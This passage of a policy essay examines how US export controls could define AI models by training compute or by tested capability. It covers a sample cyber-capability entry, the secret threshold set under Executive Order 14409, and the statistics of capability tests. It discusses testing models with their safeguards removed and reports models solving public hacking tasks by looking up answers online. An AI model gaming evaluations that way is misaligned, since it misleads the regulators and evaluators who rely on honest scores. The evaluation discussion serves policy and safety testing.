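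The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that it was some of both, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the break is mostly OpenAI catching up. Anthropic's figures fit that reading fairly well. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had never flattened out in the earlier period. The two companies used different text, so their loss levels are not directly comparable.

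Two indexes that combine many capability tests, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no matching break. METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use extra thinking, and that OpenAI's models improved by using it better before 2026 and through pretraining afterwards. This hypothesis, if correct, would explain why overall capability rose steadily while the source of the gains changed.

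The chief scientists at both companies have since discussed using loss to measure AI progress. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes it as a shared measure for safety standards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replies for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but leaves out reinforcement learning. Unlike a count of operations, loss would reflect a better algorithm. But it would be awkward to use in an export control because the result depends on the test text and on how the model divides text into tokens.

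### How a fixed line ages

A line at 10^26 operations goes wrong in two directions as time passes. Take the second relationship as given and suppose that the compute needed for some ability falls threefold every year. After one year a developer can reach the ability of the original 10^26 model with 3.3 × 10^25 operations, and after two years with

10^26 / 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25.

The result is sensitive to the rate, and the estimates above give quite different answers:

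| Source of the estimate | Fall in compute needed, per year | Compute that matches the original 10^26 model after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small runs | 1.9 times | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* | 2.5 times | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI, as reported by Redwood Research | 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 |

Even at the slowest rate, a model trained with well under a third of the threshold compute is as capable as the models the threshold was meant to cover. None of these rates includes gains from distillation or extra thinking time.

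The fall in compute also makes training affordable for more developers. Heim assumed a price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip. At that price, with the chips running at about 40 percent of their top speed, 10^26 operations cost around $125 million. A run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which a great many companies and most governments can afford.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, cites a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 operations, the 2025 threshold, and often considerably less. The company later clarified that this includes reinforcement learning. BIS would not have controlled the weights of most of these models even if entry 4E091 had still been in force, unless the rules on teacher models covered some of them.

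In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic was describing "most" of its releases in 2026, so the largest ones, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may have used more compute. If they did, a compute threshold would still have caught Mythos, which the Commerce Department restricted in June 2026 because of its capabilities. Compute may therefore still pick out the most worrying models at the very top, which counts in its favor, but it is a less reliable guide to the large group of models just below them.

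More and more models exceed fixed compute thresholds. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with each year adding more than the last. For a threshold of 10^25, the range was 103 to 306. They also found that a relative threshold, covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year.

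As models improve, many of those above a fixed compute threshold will become ordinary, and requiring licenses for them would achieve little. BIS partly addressed this by letting its threshold rise as published models improved. But the threshold could never fall below 10^26 operations, so it could not cover small models that became as capable as the older large ones.

### Compute as a first filter

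Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the main academic case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so governments were setting thresholds without good evidence. One example was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion weights. Within a year, the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 was outperforming it, despite having used about a fifth of the training compute by the usual formula.

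Heim accepts that algorithms improve and that compute is an imperfect measure of risk, but replies that a threshold should only trigger a closer look. The 2023 executive order that first used a threshold of 10^26 operations required developers above it to notify the government and share safety tests. The EU's AI Act merely presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" above 10^25 operations. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* takes the same position as Heim and calls for a way to update the threshold.

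This is a good defense of those laws, but it doesn't apply well to the 2025 export rule. A company that a reporting law covers by mistake only has to fill in some forms. Under entry 4E091, exporting a model above the compute threshold required a license for every destination unless an exception applied. BIS used the threshold as the final test instead of as a first filter followed by a closer look at what the model could do.

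A compute filter also has to be set low to be useful, because models below it are not examined further. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a filter meant to catch every model in January 2027 that is as capable as a 10^26 FLOP model was in January 2025 has to be set at about 10^25. In late 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a proposed safety threshold at that level. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said the threshold was about 100 times below the leading models, which were at roughly 10^27, and would impose costs on smaller developers.

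Sacks is right that a 10^25 threshold would no longer single out the largest models, as the forecast of 103 to 306 models also implies. But a 100-fold gap in compute doesn't show that the smaller models are harmless, because many abilities that once required more compute now appear in smaller models. Whether the burden is acceptable depends mostly on what happens to a model above the threshold. A short test might be, but a worldwide license requirement would be very hard to justify.

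### Cyberattack and biology

So far "capability" has mostly meant general ability, averaged over many kinds of task. An export-control authority cares about a few specific abilities, and there are reasons to expect compute to track those less closely.

Lorica notes that models have advanced in cybersecurity, as well as in reasoning and mathematics, as their loss has fallen. But an attack often consists of many steps that all have to work. If a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it completes a chain of 20 steps 12 percent of the time (0.9^20). At 97 percent a step, it succeeds 54 percent of the time. A modest improvement in general reliability can therefore turn a model that mostly fails into one that mostly succeeds, and the number of training operations doesn't show when this happens.

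Some researchers argue that sudden jumps of this kind come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that the underlying skill improves gradually. They may well be right about the skill, but the owner of the network still cares whether the whole attack worked. Hacking also suits reinforcement learning, because a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. A developer can therefore improve a model's hacking a good deal with training that would hardly raise its score on a general index.

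A single compute threshold does not suit every kind of model. The 2023 executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, which was a thousand times lower than the general one. Heim counted one model above it in April 2024. BIS did not include this lower threshold in entry 4E091, so a specialized biological model could have been trained with hundreds of times more compute than the executive order's threshold and still have needed no license under the entry.

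For biological models, the choice of training data matters at least as much as compute. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model released in 2025, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of concern about misuse. The model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses, even though its training took about 2 × 10^24 operations, roughly 20 times the executive order's biological threshold. Including those genomes would have made the model more dangerous with almost no change in compute.

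## Writing a capability into a legal definition

BIS could write an entry that names the capability it is worried about instead of a compute threshold, but careful companies might interpret the wording differently. One might read "dangerous cyber capabilities" as covering any model that can explain how an old computer virus worked, while another might read it as covering only a model that can break into a bank's network without help.

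To work as law, a definition based on a capability must specify the ability, the test, the version of the model, whether its safeguards are on, the tools and budget it gets, the passing score, who decides, and when the result expires.

### A sample entry

Here is an invented entry that deals with all eight. It covers a model's weights if the model completes at least 12 of the 40 tasks in a government test, on these terms:

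1. The model completes a task when it writes, without human help, an attack that runs the tester's own instructions on an up-to-date copy of widely used software.
2. Every task uses a flaw that became public only after the model's training data ends.
3. The tester uses the exact version that the company plans to export, with refusals and filters removed.
4. The model gets a listed set of tools, no internet connection, and 20 million tokens per task, which it can spend on one long attempt or many short ones.
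5. The developer runs the test first. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, may repeat it, and its result applies to exports from the day the developer receives it.
6. A result lasts six months, or until the developer trains the model further.

The first term largely determines which models the entry covers. It refers to the ability to run one's own instructions on somebody else's machine, which is much more serious than crashing a program, the most that many software flaws allow. This ability is also easy to check, for example by seeing whether the attack created a particular file on the target. But the term leaves out a lot of hacking. A model could be poor at writing attacks and still be very good at tricking employees out of their passwords, and the entry would not cover it. A drafter who adds such abilities needs a test for each one.

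The second term stops a model from passing by recalling answers from its training data. But each new generation of models has trained on more recent text, so CAISI would have to keep replacing the tasks, and scoring 12 out of 40 might be harder on the spring set than on the autumn set.

The rule on versions is a nuisance for developers, who update their models all the time. Under the sixth term, a company that fixes a minor fault has to run the whole test again before it exports anything. Allowing a little extra training without a retest, say 1 percent of the original compute, would let through the kind of change that matters. The imitation training that DeepSeek gave a smaller model in 2025 took only a few hundredths of one percent. A short retest after each update, on perhaps ten tasks, seems like a better compromise.

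Testing a model without its safeguards makes sense when the export is the weights, because whoever receives them can remove the safeguards. The entry therefore covers a model that completes 15 tasks without safeguards, even if it completes only one with them. There is a case for testing with the safeguards on when customers can only use the model through the developer's servers, so the definition has to fit the kind of access being licensed.

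The budget could be set in tokens or dollars. At $10 per million tokens, 20 million tokens cost $200. If the price halves every year, the same $200 buys 80 million tokens after two years, and a model that once failed might now pass without any change to its weights. A dollar budget therefore tracks what attackers can afford, but I expect most exporters to prefer a token budget, because falling prices wouldn't change their models' results. CAISI could raise the number of tokens at the expiry date.

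There is nothing natural about a score of 12. A model that completes a single task has already written a working attack on current software. To defend the number, the government would need some account of what a model that scores 12 lets people do that a model that scores 8 does not. (It would also need to know how much the score varies from one run to the next, which is a problem of measurement.)

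The fifth term protects an honest developer, since CAISI's result does not affect earlier exports. The drawback is that weights sent abroad the day before CAISI's letter cannot be recovered. The entry should also say that an expired result only requires the company to test again before its next export, so that copies already abroad do not become illegal when the result expires.

### What to measure

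The sample entry uses a test in one domain. A drafter could use several other measures instead:

| Measure | Example of a legal line |
|---|---|
| Domain test | Completes 12 of 40 attack tasks |
| Uplift trial | Triples the share of novices who complete an attack |
| Task length | Completes half of the hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours |
| Composite index | Scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index |
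| Reference model | Does at least as well as a named model on the same attack tasks |
| Perplexity | Predicts a fixed sample of code better than a stated level |

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people by randomly assigning volunteers to work with or without it and comparing how many in each group succeed. It is the measure closest to the harm itself, at least where a person would carry out the attack. But the result depends heavily on what the comparison group is allowed to use. Suppose 10 percent of novices succeed with only a search engine and 30 percent succeed with the new model, a gain of 20 percentage points. If 25 percent would have succeeded with a free open-weight model, the new model adds only 5 points over what was already available.

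The drafter therefore has to specify the comparison group's tools. Giving that group the best published model builds foreign availability into the definition, because a model that adds nothing to what people can already download would show no uplift. But the trial then has to be very large, because the comparison group does better and the difference to detect is smaller. By the usual formula, reliably detecting a rise in the success rate from 10 to 30 percent takes about 60 people in each group, while a rise from 25 to 30 percent takes about 1,250. No company can run a trial that large for every version of every model.

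METR measures task length by how long skilled people take over a task, and looks for the length at which a model succeeds half of the time. In a simplified form of its method, the odds of success are

odds = h / t,

where h is that length and t is how long the task at hand takes a person. A model with an h of eight hours succeeds on 80 percent of two-hour tasks (odds of 4 to 1) and 25 percent of 24-hour tasks (odds of 1 to 3). "Can do eight-hour tasks" is meaningless in a regulation without the success rate. An attacker who can try many targets may be quite happy with 25 percent. Task length also needs timings from human experts, who work at very different speeds.

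The Epoch Capabilities Index puts many benchmarks on one scale. For each model and benchmark, Epoch AI assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise as models improve. It fits all the values together. This works well for comparing models that took different tests. But the index measures general ability, which can be a poor guide to hacking. And because Epoch AI fits everything together, adding new results can move an old model's score. A regulation would have to name a frozen edition of the index, or a company could need a license because of somebody else's benchmark.

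Comparing the model with a reference model avoids several of these problems. The tester gives both models the same tasks and tools, so it matters less if one set of tasks is harder than the last. The reference should be an open-weight model so that exporters can run the comparison themselves. It also has to stay fixed. If the standard is "as good as today's best", a model stops meeting it when a better one comes out, even though the first model is as dangerous as before.

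OpenAI suggested perplexity as a yardstick in November 2026 for a different purpose, pacing AI development. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, or about as much uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely words. Under the proposal, companies would agree on limits that rise over time and show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

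Neither proposal was made for export control, and Kaplan's objections apply more strongly to a license than to an agreement on pace. Later training often makes a model more useful but slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, so the finished model could look less capable on a perplexity test than the unfinished one. A legal definition based on perplexity would therefore have to require testing before that training, and the finished weights would be controlled on the basis of a test run on earlier ones.

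A domain test scored against a fixed open-weight model looks like the most workable choice for a cyber entry. Uplift trials are too slow to classify individual models, but the government could run one or two to decide where to set the cutoff.

### Notice, vagueness and honest mistakes

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process prohibits vague laws. People of ordinary intelligence must be able to tell what a law forbids, and the law must give officials a standard to apply so that they can't enforce it as they please.

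This is less of an obstacle to technical regulations than it may sound. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court gave laws that regulate businesses more leeway, because a business can study the rules and ask the agency what they mean. It also tolerated more vagueness where the penalties are civil. A court would probably accept the sample entry, which is difficult but not vague. It would be more likely to strike down "dangerous cyber capabilities" with no further definition.

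Secret criteria raise a different problem, because exporters may not know that they need a license. In *United States v. Pulungan* (2009), a federal appeals court reversed a man's conviction for trying to export riflescopes without a license because prosecutors had not shown that he knew he needed one. The State Department, which runs the separate list for military items, had decided that the scopes were on it but had not published or explained the decision. Judge Frank Easterbrook compared keeping a designation in a desk drawer until trial to the methods of totalitarian governments.

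In *United States v. Wu* (2013), another appeals court rejected a vagueness challenge to the same military list. But it threw out two convictions because the trial judge had told the jury to accept classifications the department had made after the exports. Both cases were criminal and neither involved BIS, so they don't settle how courts would treat a classified AI threshold. But they suggest that prosecutors would struggle to convict a company for exceeding a threshold it had no way of knowing.

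Civil penalties are a bigger worry than criminal ones for a careful company, because BIS can impose them for an honest mistake. The maximum is a few hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A company that misreads its test results and sends model weights abroad under a $200 million contract could in principle owe $400 million. Criminal penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison, require a willful violation.

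Even a careful company can fail to bring out a model's full ability, so the entry should include a safe harbor. A company that follows a published test procedure and keeps its records would not be penalized if CAISI later gets a higher score from the model. The procedure has to require serious effort, or the safe harbor would give companies a reason to test badly.

### The "intrusion software" precedent

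Export-control officials have already tried to define a hacking tool by what it does. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that agree on common control lists, added items connected with "intrusion software". According to The Washington Times (2015), the aim was to keep spyware away from repressive governments.

In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) proposed adding the definition of intrusion software to the EAR. To meet the definition, software had to be designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's protective measures (Akin Gump, *BIS Proposes Broad New Licensing Requirements for Exports Involving Cybersecurity Technology*, 2015). It also had to extract or change data, or alter the normal path of a program so that it would run instructions from outside. The controls themselves applied to the systems and know-how for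 producing, operating or delivering intrusion software.

The definition described spyware fairly well, but it also described the ordinary work of security professionals. A consultant hired to test a bank's defenses uses much the same tools as a thief. The consultant has the bank's permission, but the definition did not mention permission. Under the proposal, an American would have needed a license in most cases to share the relevant know-how with a foreign person, according to Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*. A researcher in Boston who found a flaw in a German company's product might have had to apply for a license before explaining it to the company.

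The security researcher Sergey Bratus (2015) told BIS that the proposal's language was overbroad and vague, and found that the questions and answers BIS had published to clarify it fixed neither problem. The digital-rights group EFF (2015) had warned BIS about the breadth of the definition the year before and called the proposal "a disaster". The security company Symantec said the proposal would severely damage legitimate testing. By the end of July 2015, BIS was planning to withdraw the proposal and write another.

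The United States then went back to Wassenaar, whose members agreed on narrower controls in 2017, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Intrusion Preclusion* (2021). They exempted know-how exchanged to report a flaw or respond to an attack, and limited the remaining controls to tools for commanding, controlling or delivering intrusion software. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted the new version in *Information Security Controls* (2021), along with a license exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports that allows shipments to most countries. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) calls the exception "highly fact-specific" and expresses doubt that it will help with many transactions. BIS postponed the rule's effective date from January 2022 to March 7, according to International Trade Insights (2022).

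The repair was completed more than eight years after the original agreement, a longer period than the time since OpenAI released GPT-3. It added exceptions for particular purposes and recipients but left the basic description of the software largely unchanged.

That approach would be hard to copy for AI models. An exporter of a hacking tool can often find out what the customer wants it for, but a recipient of model weights can use them both to repair software and to attack it. The intrusion-software entries also apply only to items "specially designed" for the job, which a general-purpose model is not. A control on every model that can write an attack would cover many ordinary models, so an AI entry has to specify how good a model must be at writing attacks, and that requires a score.

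BIS found out about the problems in 2015 because it had asked for comments before the rule took effect. Since 2018 the export-control statute has exempted the agency from the usual duty to request comments, but anyone drafting a capability entry should still request them.

### Executive Order 14409

The US government now has an official category for AI models with advanced hacking ability, but it keeps the definition secret. President Trump created the category on June 2, 2026, with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

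Under the order, the director of the NSA makes the final determination in consultation with other officials, but the phrase "Such a determination" could refer to setting the threshold, deciding whether each model meets it, or both. Defense One (2026) describes the director as deciding which systems meet the threshold. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as giving the director both jobs, and objects that nobody outside would be able to catch the NSA's errors. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator.

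A capability definition has to specify eight things. The public text of the order states who decides and describes the ability in very general terms. It does not state which version of a model the government tests, whether safeguards are on, what tools the model gets, or when a designation ends. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is also classified and that the government will share it with developers only "as appropriate".

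This would be indefensible in a licensing rule, but the order's scheme is voluntary. Developers can choose to ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and help select those partners. The order states that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory license for developing or releasing models. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies face no penalties under the order for staying out, though doing so may put them at a disadvantage in winning government contracts.

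The disclaimer limits only what section 3 authorizes, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have by law. BIS therefore could not cite section 3 as its authority to require export licenses, but it could still use the export-control statute. Ten days later, the Commerce Department required licenses for two Anthropic models.

Critics say the scheme isn't voluntary in practice. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute wrote that a developer can decline the program but "can't decline the label", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the action against Anthropic put pressure on every other company. Its main example is OpenAI, which in June limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at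 the government's request and reportedly got approval for a broad launch in July. This is decent evidence that a government request now carries weight, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would have broken any law by refusing.

### What is known of the August framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August and went through it with leading AI companies at the White House on August 4. It had still not published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), or by October 13, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that nobody outside could tell which models it covered.

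Most public information about the framework comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities, and presents national security risks. It does not clearly define the second or third condition. During the 30-day review, which would involve several offices, the government would hold the model in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limit employees' access to it.

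Calling a model "state-of-the-art" compares it with a reference model, but nobody has named the reference. If the term means only the single best model, one company's release could take another company's model out of the category. If it means the best few, the definition has to specify how many.

The first condition leaves out open-weight models, so an open-weight model could be better at hacking than a covered one and still fall outside the framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that the condition excludes the Chinese open-weight models that Washington worries about most. Some American developers of open models are unhappy because they fear customers will prefer closed models that the government has reviewed.

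Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were close to release. Testing at that stage gives a more accurate result because the model won't change much afterward. But a company may use a model internally for months before that, and somebody could steal it during that time. The America First Policy Institute (2026) proposes covering any system at or above the developer's state-of-the-art level under the classified tests, whatever its stage of development. An export control would also need to cover unfinished models, because their weights can leave the country as easily as those of finished ones.

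### Secrecy against notice

There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret. Published tasks soon turn up in training data, and a high score may then only mean that the model has seen the answers. Publishing the tasks could also reveal flaws that software companies haven't fixed yet, and show foreign governments which attacks the NSA is most worried about.

These reasons apply much more to the tasks than to the threshold. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have long published their thresholds while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. Encryption is one of her examples. The EAR's published threshold for a common type of encryption is a key longer than 56 bits.

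The key-length threshold in encryption controls is a good precedent for openness, but it differs from a capability threshold because a company can count the bits in a key without help from the government. If BIS published "12 out of 40" and kept the 40 tasks secret, a company would know the threshold but not which side of it its model was on. De Mooy also wants developers to be able to predict, before training ends, whether the government will review their model. A capability test can't offer that, so a compute screen would have to, and she suggests keeping one alongside the tests.

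If BIS borrowed the NSA's category and required a license to export any "covered frontier model", the entry would be one line long, but exporters could not use it to classify their own products. To be fair to them, BIS would have to tell each company which of its models were covered, which is much the same as sending is-informed letters.

A public summary would help companies whose models are far from the passing score. It could state the ability tested, the tools allowed and the passing score, and include practice tasks about as hard as the secret ones. CAISI could also publish the scores of a few open-weight models on the secret test, say 7 for one and 15 for another. A company whose model did clearly worse on the practice tasks than the model that scored 7 could export with some confidence. A company whose model fell between those two would need to ask before exporting.

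CAISI may not be free to publish such material. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites reports that the government told CAISI to stop publishing its test results for frontier models.

For companies with borderline models, the better remedy is a ruling on request. The executive order already lets developers ask whether a model is covered, although the public text doesn't make the answer binding. For an export control, the government would test the weights in secret and give a yes-or-no answer, which it would have to honor for that version of the model until a stated date. De Mooy would add written reasons, a right of appeal, and a default in the developer's favor if the deadline passes without a ruling. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that research centers with government contracts and secure facilities assess the models, while cleared agencies keep the final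 decision. This would add time and cost, but the NSA would no longer be the only judge of its own test.

Rulings reveal information about the threshold. If a company's own tests roughly track the secret one, each ruling on a well-chosen version halves the range in which the threshold could lie. Five such rulings would narrow a range of 40 tasks to 40 / 2^5, or about one task. Limiting how many rulings each company can request would slow this. The bigger practical problems are that the company has to wait for a ruling before it exports, and that small developers may have no staff with the security clearances to discuss the result.

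### A temporary entry

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can control an item before it has worked out a permanent definition. Its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2012) created the "0Y521 series" for items that deserve control but fit no existing entry. The Y stands for a letter that depends on the type of item, such as D for software and E for technology. Commerce can add an item if the Defense and State Departments agree that it gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies a control.

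An entry lasts one year. BIS can normally extend it twice, a year at a time, if the government has proposed a matching control to the relevant group of countries. The head of BIS can extend it further by finding that this serves national security or foreign policy. If BIS neither extends an entry nor moves the item to a permanent one, the item becomes EAR99 and usually no longer needs a license.

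Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests using the series for AI once BIS has identified the technical parameters that worry it. The series would fix the worst problem with a secret threshold, because exporters are bound only by the descriptions BIS publishes and have no duty to guess or ask whether an unlisted item should be listed. The expiry date also suits AI, where a definition may be out of date after a year.

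The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used the series for AI software before. Its *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (January 2020) added software for training neural networks to recognize objects in satellite and aerial images. The entry covered only programs that did all four of these things: let the user mark examples of an object through a graphical interface, standardized the examples' scale, color and rotation, trained a network on them, and used the network to find the object in new images. A year later, BIS extended the control to January 2022, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software* (2021).

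This definition described the product by its functions, and it was narrower than the intrusion-software proposal because it required all four together. An engineer could have classified the product from its manual, because its developers had built each function on purpose. But developers often discover a model's hacking ability only when they test it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, so the same drafting technique won't work for AI models.

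The series offers another option, because its rules allow BIS to identify an item by model number or by a broader description. BIS could test a model, find that it crosses the secret threshold, and publish its name. The company would then know that its model was controlled, the tasks would stay secret, and other developers would get at least a hint of the level that concerns the government. The entry would also have to cover retrained versions of the named model, or the developer could avoid the control by updating the model. BIS would have to test each model before naming it, so this works only if the government gets access to models before their weights go abroad.

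Companies would dislike several of the terms. The license requirement applies to every country except Canada, so it would cover weights sent to Britain or Japan. The only standing exception is for US government use, although BIS can add others for a particular item if the Defense and State Departments agree. BIS has also excluded these classifications from its appeals process, whereas De Mooy recommends allowing appeals. BIS could soften the exclusion by promising to retest a model at the developer's request.

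The search for a permanent control may also fail. The Bureau of Industry and Security added one item in August 2016 and reports that the government sent a proposal for it to the Nuclear Suppliers Group within the year. But the natural forum for AI models is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, could block a proposal.

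## Measuring a capability closely enough to decide a license

Once an entry names a test and a passing score, somebody has to run the test, and a licensing official has to decide from an uncertain measurement whether a company needs a license. The company may well contest the decision. Researchers can simply report the uncertainty. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, it gave 95 percent intervals for its results and wrote that the model "probably" had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at the time.

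### Choosing tasks and keeping them secret

Question sets are the easiest tests to lengthen. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI, which the government had just renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The best models get about 67 percent right, and with that many questions the sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way. But the score measures how well a model answers chemistry questions, which is far from measuring whether it could help someone make a weapon.

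"Capture-the-flag" tasks are closer to a real attack. The model has to break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. A cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to chain many steps together, is closer still. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Testers usually have fewer of the tasks that more closely resemble the harm, and in May 2026 AISI had two ranges.

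The tester also has to know whether the tasks can be solved. ExploitGym is a public set of 898 real software flaws, and the model has to use each one to run its own code on the target. Its developers estimate that only 60 to 70 percent of the flaws allow this. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) therefore treats 65 percent as the maximum score, so a model that scores 60 percent has solved about 92 percent of the solvable tasks. A regulation with a threshold of 70 percent of the raw score might never have covered any model.

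Models with internet access can look up the answers to public tasks. CAISI read the transcripts of models working on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, and found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a task with an answer from the internet, and one in which o3 had. Cutting off internet access prevents this but makes the test less realistic, since attackers can look things up. Secret tasks are a better remedy, but a developer that hosts the model during the test could read every task in its logs. To keep the tasks secret, the government needs a copy of the weights, or at least a setup in which the developer can't keep records.

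### How many tasks are enough

Suppose the legal line is a 50 percent success rate, and a model succeeds on 22 of 40 tasks with one try at each. Its score is 55 percent. On another 40 tasks of the same kind it might have managed 18, or 26. The usual approximation for the uncertainty is

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. Here the margin is about 15 percentage points. A slightly more accurate formula gives a 95 percent interval from 40 to 69 percent, so the official doesn't know which side of the line the model is on.

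If the model succeeds on 220 of 400 tasks, the score is still 55 percent, but the interval runs from 50.1 to 59.8 percent, so its lower end is just above the threshold. Using ten times as many tasks shrinks the margin of error only by a factor of about three.

Writing 400 hard tasks is a lot of work. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest-running part of the institute's set, tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, consists of six tasks. It's tempting to run 40 tasks ten times each instead. That gives 400 results, but a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, so the results carry less information than 400 separate tasks would. Statisticians allow for this with

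effective number of results = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where m is the number of runs per task and r, between 0 and 1, measures how alike the runs on one task are. With ten runs per task and an r of 0.5, the 400 runs are worth about 73 independent results. The interval is 44 to 66 percent, which still straddles the line.

A drafter can get a firmer answer by having the entry refer to the model's success rate on these particular 40 tasks. The luck involved in choosing the tasks then no longer matters. Only the variation between runs remains, and the same data give an interval of about 52 to 58 percent, which puts the model above the threshold. This improves legal certainty, but the government then needs a separate argument that the 40 tasks represent the attacks it is worried about, and it has to make that argument again each time CAISI replaces them.

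### Who should bear the doubt

More data will not settle every case, so the rule has to specify which side an unclear result counts against. The three possible rules below assume 40 independent tasks and a line at a 50 percent success rate. "Prove" means to get a result that would occur less than 5 percent of the time if the model's true success rate were exactly 50 percent.

| Rule | Successes that trigger a license | Chance of a needless license if the true rate is 40% | Chance of missing a model whose true rate is 60% |
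|---|---|---|---|
| Government must prove that the model is over the line | 26 or more | 0.1% | 68% |
| The raw score decides | 20 or more | 13% | 7% |
| Company must prove that the model is under the line | 15 or more | 68% | 0.1% |

The model with 22 successes needs no license if the government has to prove its case, but it needs one under either of the other rules.

Putting the burden on the government fits how the law usually treats people who face penalties, and companies would certainly argue for it. The case for putting it on the company is that nobody can recall leaked weights, whereas applying for a needless license mostly means delay and legal fees for the company, at least if BIS grants it.

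One way to choose is to compare the costs of the two mistakes. On average, requiring a license does less damage whenever

chance that the model is over the line > N / (N + M),

where N is the cost of a needless license and M is the cost of a missed danger. If missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad, the official should require a license once the chance exceeds 1/11, or 9 percent. Assume that every true rate was equally likely before the test. A score of 16 out of 40 then leaves an 11 percent chance that the model is over the line, and a score of 15 leaves 6 percent, so the cutoff should be 16.

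Governments are unlikely to publish such a ratio, but every cutoff implies one. On the same assumption, a cutoff of 26 implies that a needless license is at least 15 times as bad as a missed danger, which seems very hard to defend for model weights.

Testing in two stages would make this much less contentious. A model with 14 successes or fewer would need no license, a model with 26 or more would need one, and CAISI would give any model in between a much larger test of 400 tasks. A model with a true success rate of 20 percent would clear the first stage 99 percent of the time, so most developers would never reach the second. In the larger test, even a rule that puts the burden of proof on the government, by requiring a license only at 217 successes or more, would miss a model with a true rate of 60 percent less than 1 percent of the time. The second stage needs a deadline because the company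 would have to keep the weights in the country until it ended.

### The budget and the number of tries

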